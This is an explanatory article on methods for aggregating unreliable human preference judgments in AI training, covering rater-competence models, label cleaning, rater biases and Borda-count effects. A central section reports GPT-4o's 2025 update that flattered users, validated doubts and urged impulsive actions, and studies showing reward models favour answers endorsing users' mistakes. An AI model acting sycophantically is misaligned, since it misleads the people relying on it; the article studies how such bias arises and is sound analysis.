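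In practice, Shejole and colleagues add a term to the denominator that pulls competences toward zero. Suppose a rater starts with a competence of 0.8 and every comparison has a gap of 1. If the rater makes ten comparisons and picks the higher-scored item in eight, the first update raises the competence to 0.89. If the rater makes only one comparison and picks the higher-scored item, the update lowers it to 0.40. The added term is sensible, but it means that a low competence can indicate either a bad rater or one who has made few comparisons.

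The formula also doesn't determine a unique set of scores and competences. Doubling every score and halving every competence leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Adding a constant to every score also leaves them unchanged, as in plain Bradley–Terry. After each round, BoRaEM therefore shifts the scores to an average of zero, rescales them to a standard size, and adjusts the competences to compensate. As a result, competences are meaningful only relative to one another, and a competence of 1 no longer indicates a perfect rater.

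Neither adjustment determines which end of the ranking is the top. As with the swapped labels in Dawid–Skene, multiplying every score and every competence by −1 leaves the fit to the data unchanged. BoRaEM starts every rater at +0.8, which assumes that most of them are honest. Shejole and colleagues report that starting at −0.8 works just as well, and they attribute this to the symmetry. But the symmetry implies that starting at −0.8 should reverse the ranking, so their scoring presumably corrected for the reversal.

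They also prove that, under certain conditions, any solution the maximization step converges to is close to the best one for that step. The theorem assumes all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1. At the largest gap this allows, even a perfect rater would choose the better item only 55% of the time, so the guarantee covers only items that are nearly indistinguishable.

### Faces, reading passages and planted spammers

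Shejole and colleagues used two real datasets. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two people looked older, and the people's actual ages determine the correct answer. In Passage, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about which of two texts was harder to read, and standard reading levels determine the correct answer. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that a method puts in the right order.

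| Method | FaceAge accuracy | FaceAge running time | Passage accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 0.9 s | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 138 s | 70.02% |
| HBTL (BoRaEM's formula, different fitting) | 79.20% | 83 s | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 6.6 s | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, modelling the raters gains 0.2 percentage points over ignoring their differences. The gain is small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed spammers using gold questions, which were pairs with a large age difference. On Passage the gain is larger, about 1.6 points, but Crowd-BT does best. BoRaEM's clearest advantage is speed.

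All of these methods still get about a fifth of the FaceAge pairs wrong. In some of those pairs, the two people are close in age. In others, someone probably looks older or younger than they are to nearly everyone, and no weighting of raters can correct that. FactorBT, which Bugakova and colleagues published in 2019, can account for shared bias. It assumes that a rater sometimes judges the items and sometimes responds to an irrelevant feature, such as which side of the screen an item is on. A developer could presumably enter answer length as such a feature, but would have to suspect beforehand that length was biasing raters.

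Shejole and colleagues tested resistance to attack by adding artificial raters to FaceAge. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side, and some inverted their answers. A final test mixed the types equally. As the share of added raters rose to 44.4%, BoRaEM and HBTL held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while plain Bradley–Terry lost much of its accuracy.

That is good evidence of protection against spammers and crude saboteurs. It is weaker evidence of protection against collusion, because none of the attackers had a particular target. A group that answered 95 ordinary comparisons honestly and lied on the five it cared about would keep high competence scores, and its lies would get almost full weight. The attackers were also always a minority. If most raters reversed their answers, a start at +0.8 would favour the reversed ranking.

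The same problem arises in the simulations. In the main set, Shejole and colleagues drew competences evenly from −1 to 1, so honest and reversed raters balanced on average. Votes from such a crowd can't show which end of the ranking is the top, yet BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT all did well. Unless the random draws favoured honest raters, something other than the votes must have determined the ranking's direction. A developer whose real raters were that evenly divided would need gold questions.

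When Shejole and colleagues removed the adversaries and drew competences from 0 to 1, plain Bradley–Terry did better than BoRaEM on sparse data. With 500 raters and 2,000 comparisons, for example, each rater makes four comparisons on average, which is too few to estimate the rater's competence well, and the poor estimates add noise to the scores.

Sparse data is also the main obstacle to using BoRaEM on AI preferences. Each FaceAge photograph appears in about 55 comparisons, while an answer in a preference dataset usually appears in one pair, judged by a few people at most. BoRaEM also cannot score an answer nobody has compared, whereas a reward model can because it takes the text as input. Shejole and colleagues leave for future work a version of BoRaEM that learns from items' features.

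### Dawid–Skene before DPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), a method for AI preference data that first cleans up the labels and then changes how much each pair counts in training.

They reduce every judgment to one of three labels: A is better, B is better, or tie. They then fit a Dawid–Skene model in which each rater has a three-by-three confusion matrix, and take the most probable label for each pair. If that label is a tie, they drop the pair, because DPO needs a winner and a loser. A rater's reliability score is the average of the matrix's three diagonal entries, which are the rater's accuracies on pairs the model labels A, B, and tie.

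The second stage measures agreement. Leaving out tie votes, it adds up the reliability scores behind each answer and converts them to shares $P_A$ and $P_B$. The pair's agreement $s$ and training weight are

$$s=1+P_A\log_2 P_A+P_B\log_2 P_B,\qquad \text{weight}=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\big)$$

and the weight multiplies the pair's DPO loss. The default $\lambda$ is 1. With four equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 split gets 0.59, and a 2–2 split gets 0.50. An even split therefore still counts more than half as much as a unanimous vote.

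Reliability barely affects these weights. Most raters in MultiPref have reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. If two raters at 0.8 choose A and two at 0.5 choose B, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Reliability matters much more in the first stage, where it can decide which answer wins.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which had 227 raters, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and its variants SimPO and IPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on labels from an unweighted vote, also without ties.

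They measured success on two benchmarks in which a language model judges whether the trained model's answer beats a reference answer from a version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and gives a raw win rate and one adjusted for length, because judges tend to favour longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions.

For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, the adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, and the Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. RGPO did better in 32 of the 36 comparisons across all models, datasets and training methods. Huang and colleagues mark 15 of these improvements as statistically significant, 10 of which come from SimPO.

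The largest changes also came with SimPO. On MultiPref, RGPO raised Qwen's raw AlpacaEval win rate from 69.1% to 85.4%. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO training cut Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. RGPO brought it up to 26.1%, still well below its level before training.

All four losses involved Qwen, the stronger model. On MultiPref, its Arena-Hard win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO and from 81.3% to 80.9% with IPO. On HelpSteer2, its raw AlpacaEval win rate fell by about half a point with both DPO and IPO. These losses are small, as are many of the gains.

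### Where the gains come from

Huang and colleagues also ran each stage separately, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted vote | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both (RGPO) | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |
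| Unweighted vote, unsure judgments removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Agreement weights alone produced almost no improvement. Most of the gain came from the inferred labels, and adding the weights to them gave about another point.

But inferring labels changes both which answer wins a pair and which pairs remain in the training set. On MultiPref, 12.3% of pairs were ties under an unweighted vote and 29.0% were ties under Dawid–Skene. On HelpSteer2, the share rose from 11.7% to 31.9%. Huang and colleagues dropped all ties, so RGPO was trained on 7,424 MultiPref pairs and the ordinary methods on 9,177.

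They also report faster training, with an epoch of DPO on Llama taking 3,355 seconds instead of 4,125. This 19% reduction in time matches the 19% reduction in pairs, so the smaller dataset accounts for the whole saving.

The tie label may also account for much of RGPO's improvement. Hidden classes are fitted to whatever best explains the votes, so the tie label could easily cover pairs on which raters disagree as well as pairs of equally good answers. RGPO would then mainly remove contested pairs, some of which may reflect real differences in what people want.

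A simple test would be to keep the unweighted vote, remove the 1,753 most evenly split of the remaining pairs, and train on the rest. If that matched RGPO, a developer wouldn't need to estimate anyone's reliability. Huang and colleagues didn't run this test. Their closest comparison removed judgments that raters had marked as unsure or guessed (last row of the table). It recovered half of the Arena-Hard gain, although it removed only 1,712 of 41,844 individual judgments, or 4%.

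Huang and colleagues' results also give some reason to keep contested pairs. Their function for turning agreement into a weight never goes below 0.5. When they used the agreement measure directly as the weight, giving an evenly split pair 0 and a 3–1 split 0.19, the adjusted AlpacaEval win rate fell to 35.5%, no better than ordinary DPO. Setting $\lambda=3$, which keeps all the weights between 0.50 and 0.66, gave the best AlpacaEval results of the six values tried.

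As $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 to 3, the adjusted win rate goes from 36.1% to 38.3%, down to 36.4%, then up to 39.1%. This spread is as large as RGPO's gain over DPO. The published settings list a single random seed, and significance tests on one training run can't show how much the result would change if Huang and colleagues retrained the model.

### What the reliability scores measure

The reliability score is an average that weights ties equally with wins for A and wins for B, so a score of 0.65 does not mean 65% accuracy. A rater who never declares a tie scores zero on that third of the average and can't get above 0.67, even after judging every clear pair correctly. The mean score on MultiPref is 0.646, and some raters with middling scores may simply dislike calling ties.

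Raters with few judgments are also a problem. Huang and colleagues found that most of the MultiPref raters who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs. BoRaEM deliberately pulls such raters' scores toward zero, whereas the low scores in MultiPref are unstable estimates. A developer who used them to dismiss raters would mostly dismiss newcomers.

Huang and colleagues also write that the scores account for difficulty, so raters who get many ambiguous pairs aren't unfairly penalized. But the Dawid–Skene model has no measure of difficulty, so the scores can account for it only to the extent that ambiguous pairs end up in the tie class.

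HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each judgment's position in the record as a stand-in. They labeled everyone listed first "rater 0", everyone listed second "rater 1", and so on up to six. The resulting reliability scores range from 0.479 to 0.699, but it isn't clear whose reliability they describe.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the positions aren't real people, but argue that they behave differently enough to be useful. For instance, scores in the first three positions are higher and vary less, and the last position shows the smallest differences between answers. These patterns could come from how the dataset's creators ordered the judgments. They could also arise because some pairs have five judgments and others six, so the last position covers a different set of pairs. Huang and colleagues also point to the improved win rates on HelpSteer2, but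 dropping contested pairs could explain those without any information about raters.

In one RGPO example, someone asked for good ways to keep food warm, and both answers were sensible lists. Two raters preferred A and two preferred B. RGPO labeled A the winner and gave the pair a low weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes judgments people make without any underlying preference. Some of these four judgments may well be of that kind, but a reliability model still has to count two of the raters as mistaken.

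The benchmarks also don't show whether RGPO correctly identified the reliable raters. A win rate shows only how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers, and the judge may share the raters' biases. Researchers could test this directly by holding out some human judgments and checking whether the inferred labels predict them better than a majority vote does, or by comparing the reliability scores with raters' performance on gold questions.

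### Cleaning data without knowing who judged

When a dataset has one label per pair and no rater identities, cleaning methods can get a second opinion from a model.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model they are training. They first called their method latent collective preference optimization. It borrows Crowd-BT's assumption that a label is correct with probability $\eta$, the rater's reliability. If the model in training gives the recorded preference a probability $p$, the chance that the label is correct is

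$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

With $\eta=0.9$, if the model assigns the recorded preference a probability of $p=0.5$, $w$ is 0.9. At $p=0.1$, $w$ falls to 0.5, and the label has no net effect. At $p=0.02$, $w$ is 0.16, and training pushes mostly toward the answer the rater rejected. After each batch, the method moves $\eta$ toward the average $w$ of the rater's labels.

The method can track individual raters, but Cao and colleagues treated all the labels in their main experiments as one rater's because the datasets don't identify raters. For Mistral-7B trained with DPO, the method raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% when $\eta$ started at 0.9, but only to about 31% when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

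Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers a rater's true reliability if the model's predictions already match the true preferences. In a test with artificial noise, the estimates closely followed the noise level. But random noise is a favourable case, because a model can learn the pattern in the clean labels and detect the exceptions. If most raters favour long answers, the model learns to favour them too. A correct vote for a shorter answer then looks like an error, and the method may train against it.

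In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways to clean preference data without rater identities, using a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Some methods ask GPT-4o to judge each pair again, some use reward models, and others select data by features such as the complexity of the question. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama3-8B on the cleaned data, and had a separate reward model score the trained model's answers. Higher scores in the table are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

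| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o disagrees with the label: remove pair | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: remove pair | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models disagree: flip label | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs whose labels most of the six reward models disagreed with gave the highest score on all four datasets. Flipping those labels instead did worse than no cleaning on three of them. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data, and some of the flagged labels were correct. Flipping a label doesn't fix a poor prompt, which is a reason for caution about methods like RE-PO that partly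 reverse a label when the model strongly disagrees with it.

The advantage of the six-model vote is less consistent in other tests. When Yeh and Li repeated the HelpSteer2 test with four other language models, three scored lower with this cleaning than without it. They also had GPT-4o compare how models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data answered 200 questions. In that comparison, the six-model vote with removal came first on only one of the four datasets.

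Yeh and Li point out that without verified labels they can't measure how many bad labels a method catches or how many good ones it throws away. Grading the results with a reward model makes this harder to judge, because that model may share biases, such as a bias toward long answers, with the six reward models that cleaned the data.

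## GPT-4o's 2025 sycophancy update: when most raters share a bias

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

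OpenAI published two accounts of the update within a week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training and testing in more detail.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

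OpenAI is a good source on what it put into the update, but its explanation of the result is more tentative. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback likely amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports training the same model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal mattered.

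A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately could together reward sycophancy. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off an answer that endorses a user's false claim, and user feedback adds 2. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the answer loses 0.4 points overall. A change that raises the weight of user feedback to 27% still leaves a loss of 0.19. A second change of the same size raises it to 34%, and the answer now gains 0.02 points. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, and each adjustment in the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial.

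Before release, the combined model's results generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

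The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs signal because both relied on users' approval. If users like flattery, a more flattering model scores better in both training and the test.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when the metrics are good. It also planned an optional early trial for users. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might help if people tire of flattery, but satisfaction is still a measure of approval.

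### How much do raters favour agreement?

The most commonly cited study, by Sharma and colleagues (2023), analysed existing human preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) summarises it as finding that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Later studies have found a weaker and less uniform preference.

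Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026): Anthropic's HH-RLHF, judged by crowd workers; Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, with raters from five countries. They selected conversations in which the user made a claim, and used a language model to grade whether the claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On 299 test items, the model's grades matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time.

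The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which the more agreeable answer was preferred minus the share in which the less agreeable one was preferred.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

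Much of this agreement is deserved, since a rater who prefers an answer that confirms a true claim isn't making a mistake. The last row is worrying, and the datasets differ sharply on it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, because they may share the misconception in the question. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, and ChatGPT users who click thumbs up or down are also judging answers to their own questions. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and so do the answers within each pair.

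In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate sycophancy. They took 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and used a language model to write a more sycophantic version of an answer to each. Three people judged each pair, and the majority of them chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75–85% of the time. The rewriting may have been too crude to fool people. For example, one sample begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" With only 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so human raters could still modestly favor agreement.

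People may react differently in a real conversation. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each of 398 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers on a truthfulness benchmark, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

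But the participants discussed policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, or got feedback on emails they had written, rather than taking the benchmark. Their ratings therefore show how people feel about an assistant that pushes back, not whether they would knowingly choose a false answer. The two sycophantic versions scored no better than the uninstructed one, so people seem to have disliked pushback more than they enjoyed extra flattery.

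### How training enlarges a small bias

These biases are mostly modest, but training can magnify them. The standard RLHF objective penalizes drift from the starting model, with a penalty of strength $\tau$. Its optimal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model endorses a false claim 30% of the time, and raters prefer an endorsement to a correction 62% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model then scores endorsements about 0.5 points higher than corrections. After training, the model endorses the claim 41% of the time with $\tau=1$, 76% with $\tau=0.25$, and 98% with $\tau=0.1$.

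More data would not prevent this. Shapira and colleagues' analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, and the reward model still inherits the raters' bias. When training pressure is weak and the Bradley–Terry model fits the data, sycophancy on a given question rises if this average is positive:

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{endorsement preferred})}{P(\text{correction preferred})}\right]$$

The average covers pairs with one answer that endorses the claim and one that corrects it. A few pairs in which raters strongly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer the endorsement. If raters prefer the endorsement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, $B$ is about −0.11 and weak training reduces sycophancy.

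Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score answers higher when they agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added signs that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. Endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

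### Length and confident tone

The clearest experiment on length comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising attorneys compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced at three levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers then regenerated the weaker documents to make them longer than the better ones, and asked 12 of the attorneys to judge 300 pairs again. The rate at which they preferred the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

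If the change reversed only the effect of length, length accounted for about two-thirds of the better documents' original advantage over chance. That estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 43% to 94%. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, which would make some of the switch in preference reasonable.

Ordinary users show a smaller association. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The study controlled for which models wrote the answers and for other features of the text. Answers with a one-standard-deviation advantage in length had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 52%. The same advantage in bold text went with 11.0% higher odds.

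The evidence on confident tone is thinner and mixed. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier work in which confident wording increased people's trust even in wrong answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust and satisfaction than too little or too much confidence. Trusting an answer also differs from preferring it to another, so neither finding measures the size of the bias in preference data.

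### Why votes alone cannot reveal the error

Suppose 100 raters judge 1,000 pairs of answers. In 100 of those pairs, the user has made a false claim, and 70 of the raters choose the answer that endorses it. Exactly the same votes could occur if the claims were true and the 70 raters were right.

Majority vote, Dawid–Skene and every other method that uses only the votes must give the same result in both worlds, because the input is the same. In one of the worlds, that result is wrong for all 100 pairs. More votes of the same kind don't help, since they would also be the same in both worlds.

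Statisticians usually choose between such worlds by assuming that raters are mostly right. A bias shared by most raters makes that assumption false, as it did for Dawid–Skene when three of five raters always picked the longer answer. A developer needs information beyond the votes to tell the worlds apart.

### Gold questions

The most direct source is gold questions. Shejole and colleagues write that many platforms test workers on them by default, but that the questions can be costly and suitable ones often don't exist.

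The gold questions must also include cases where the bias leads to the wrong answer. Suppose one rater always picks the answer that agrees with the user, and the user is right in 80% of the gold questions. This rater scores 80%, the same as a careful rater who makes random mistakes 20% of the time. On the questions where the user is wrong, the first rater scores zero, while the careful one still scores 80%. A developer who hasn't thought of sycophancy probably won't include enough of these questions, just as OpenAI's release tests didn't cover it.

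Gold questions can also measure the crowd's error without scoring individuals. If experts check 200 pairs in which the user is wrong and find that the majority chose the better response in 120, the crowd's accuracy on such pairs is about 60%, give or take seven points. A small trusted set can help even when many raters are hostile.

Developers already use this approach on AI preference data, as OpenAI did when choosing raters for InstructGPT. It works best for questions of fact, because a gold label for tone may just reflect what the researcher likes.

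A related approach adjusts for what raters are able to judge. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* modifies the Bradley–Terry model according to how well a rater's feedback is likely to match the rater's true preferences. In its test, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than those trained with existing methods. But someone has to estimate which answers raters judge badly, and that can't be done from votes alone.

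### Features that should not matter

A developer who suspects a particular bias can put it into the model. FactorBT, from Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, does this with the formula

$$P(i \succ_k j)=\sigma(\gamma_k)\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)+\big(1-\sigma(\gamma_k)\big)\,\sigma(x_{kij}\cdot b_k)$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the items' scores, $\sigma(\gamma_k)$ is the chance that rater $k$ judges the items properly, $x_{kij}$ lists the irrelevant features of the comparison, and $b_k$ contains the rater's reactions to those features.

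Suppose a rater judges properly 70% of the time and otherwise picks the left-hand item with 88% probability. If one item is better by 1 point, the rater picks it 78% of the time when it is on the left but only 55% of the time when it is on the right. The items haven't changed, so the difference must come from position. Comparing choices in both orders reveals this bias even if every rater shares it.

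Bugakova and colleagues tested FactorBT on the Passage data described earlier. They added artificial raters who always chose the first passage, until there were as many of these as real workers. FactorBT was the only method tested whose accuracy stayed stable.

They also compared the first page of Google results with the fifth page of results from Yandex, a rival search engine. The workers came from a platform owned by Yandex and tended to favour its results. FactorBT still put Google ahead even as the researchers added raters who always chose the left side. In another test, which mixed left-biased and Yandex-biased raters, the older Crowd-BT model looked more stable, although it doesn't model either bias.

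BARP, which Ferrara and colleagues published in 2024, treats bias as a change in how good an item looks to a rater. In the form that Shejole and colleagues give, the probability is

$$P(i \succ_k j)=\sigma\big(s_i-s_j+\theta_k(\delta_i-\delta_j)\big)$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if item $i$ belongs to a chosen group and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_k$ is rater $k$'s bias toward that group. If the group is "long answers" and $\theta_k=0.5$, this rater treats every long answer as half a point better than it is.

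BARP can find raters who are more biased than others, but it can't determine from the votes alone how much bias all the raters share. Adding 0.5 to every rater's bias $\theta_k$ and subtracting 0.5 from every long answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If long answers beat short ones 62% of the time, they may be half a point better, or they may be equally good and the raters may have a half-point bias toward length. To distinguish these cases, the method needs a further assumption, such as that the two groups being compared are equally good on average. That may be reasonable for male and female job applicants, but it is harder to justify for long and short answers, because long answers are often more complete.

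To use FactorBT, a researcher likewise has to know that a feature is irrelevant. A researcher can swap the positions of two answers without changing either one, but can't lengthen an answer without changing its text. When length and quality are as closely correlated as they were in the lawyers' original comparisons, a statistical model has little basis for separating them.

BARP's published tests used simulated comparisons, judgments of age and law-school scores. Zilinskas and colleagues have used a simpler relative of these models on AI preferences, with the same coefficients for all voters:

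$$P(A \text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(m_A-m_B+\sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta f\Big)$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two models' strengths, $\Delta f$ is the difference between their answers on feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is that feature's association with winning. The data can help estimate $\gamma_f$ because the same model's answers vary in length. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But when the researchers compared the adjusted ranking with outside benchmarks, it was not a better measure of capability. They recommend publishing both rankings, which is sensible because they can't tell how much of the length effect is bias.

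Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the same kind of outside knowledge to reward models. They created pairs in which one answer had an exaggerated feature, such as padding or flattery, labelled that answer as the loser, and further trained the models on these pairs. The models then disagreed with human majorities on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%, and their performance on a general benchmark changed little. Because the researchers decided which answer lost, the method depends on their judgment that the feature was undesirable.

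### Asking raters to predict other raters

Under the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017, each rater answers a question and predicts how other raters will answer. The rule then selects the answer that gets more votes than the raters predicted, even if it comes second. No one has to know the answer or name the bias to use the rule.

Suppose a user writes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Answer A agrees, while answer B says the capital is Harrisburg. Raters know from experience that about 90% of people choose the agreeing answer when the user is right, and about 60% do when the user is wrong. Each rater starts out thinking the user is equally likely to be right or wrong, then treats their own reaction as evidence about which is true.

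For a rater who prefers A, the chance that the user is right is $0.9/(0.9+0.6)=60\%$, so they expect A to get $0.6\times90+0.4\times60=78\%$ of the votes. For a rater who prefers B, the chance is $0.1/(0.1+0.4)=20\%$, so they expect A to get 66%.

The user is wrong, so 60 out of 100 raters choose A. The average prediction for A across all 100 raters is $0.6\times78+0.4\times66=73.2\%$. B receives 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 26.8%, so the rule correctly chooses B, whereas majority vote chooses A. If the user had been right, A would have received 90% of the votes against a prediction of 76.8%, and both methods would have chosen A.

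The rule works here because raters aren't sure which case they are in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%, while the actual vote lands at one end of that range. This requires raters to estimate fairly accurately how often people make the error. If the 60 raters who choose A expect it to get 65% of the vote, and the 40 who choose B expect A to get only 30%, the average prediction for A is 51%. A's actual 60% then looks surprisingly popular, and the rule picks the wrong answer. This could realistically happen because people often overestimate how many others agree with them.

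The rule also requires raters' choices to depend partly on the truth. If raters like long answers and ignore correctness, their votes and predictions contain no information about which answer is correct. The rule can't resolve disagreements about taste, because they have no correct answer.

Preference datasets normally record what raters chose but not what they expected others to choose, so a developer would have to collect new data to try the rule, and pay for the extra time. Dishonest predictions could also change the result. In the Philadelphia example, if 20 of the 60 raters who chose A had predicted that nobody else would choose it, the average prediction would have fallen to 57.6%, and A would have won.

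## Raters with different values: what a single reward function learns

For some conversations in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful and honest of two answers, and for others they chose the less harmful one. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. A rater judging helpfulness would prefer an answer that lists the tools, and a rater judging harm would prefer a refusal. Neither rater is mistaken, but the pooled data contains one vote for each answer and doesn't record why the raters disagreed.

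Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's instructions, income or values. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' votes. Most customers are well off and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants (US government aid for low-income students), so the assistant learns to leave the grants out. This benefits most users slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

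### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to such pooled votes ranks answers by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. Under this rule, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival a voter places lower. The Borda count of an AI answer $y$ is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another answer $y'$ to the same question.

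Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the model fits the votes as well as it can, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r_y-r_{y'})\big]$$

The right-hand side rises with $r_y$, so answers with higher scores always have higher Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Real reward models have neither, so they follow Borda count only approximately.

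In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs, the rule departs from both majority opinion and average benefit. Sixty percent of raters value answer X at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value answer Y at 3, and the other 10%, who all value X at 0, value Y at 1. Everyone values answer Z at 2.

| Answer | Average value | Wins | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6.0 | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
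| Y | 2.8 | 40% against X, 90% against Z | 65% |
| Z | 2.0 | 40% against X, 10% against Y | 25% |

X has the highest average value and beats each rival, but Y gets the highest reward because it beats Z so often. Without Z, X would come first. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and here each extra paraphrase of Z would strengthen Y. They also note that taking the majority label for each pair before training replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats. X would then win, so what looks like routine data cleaning can change which answer the model learns to give.

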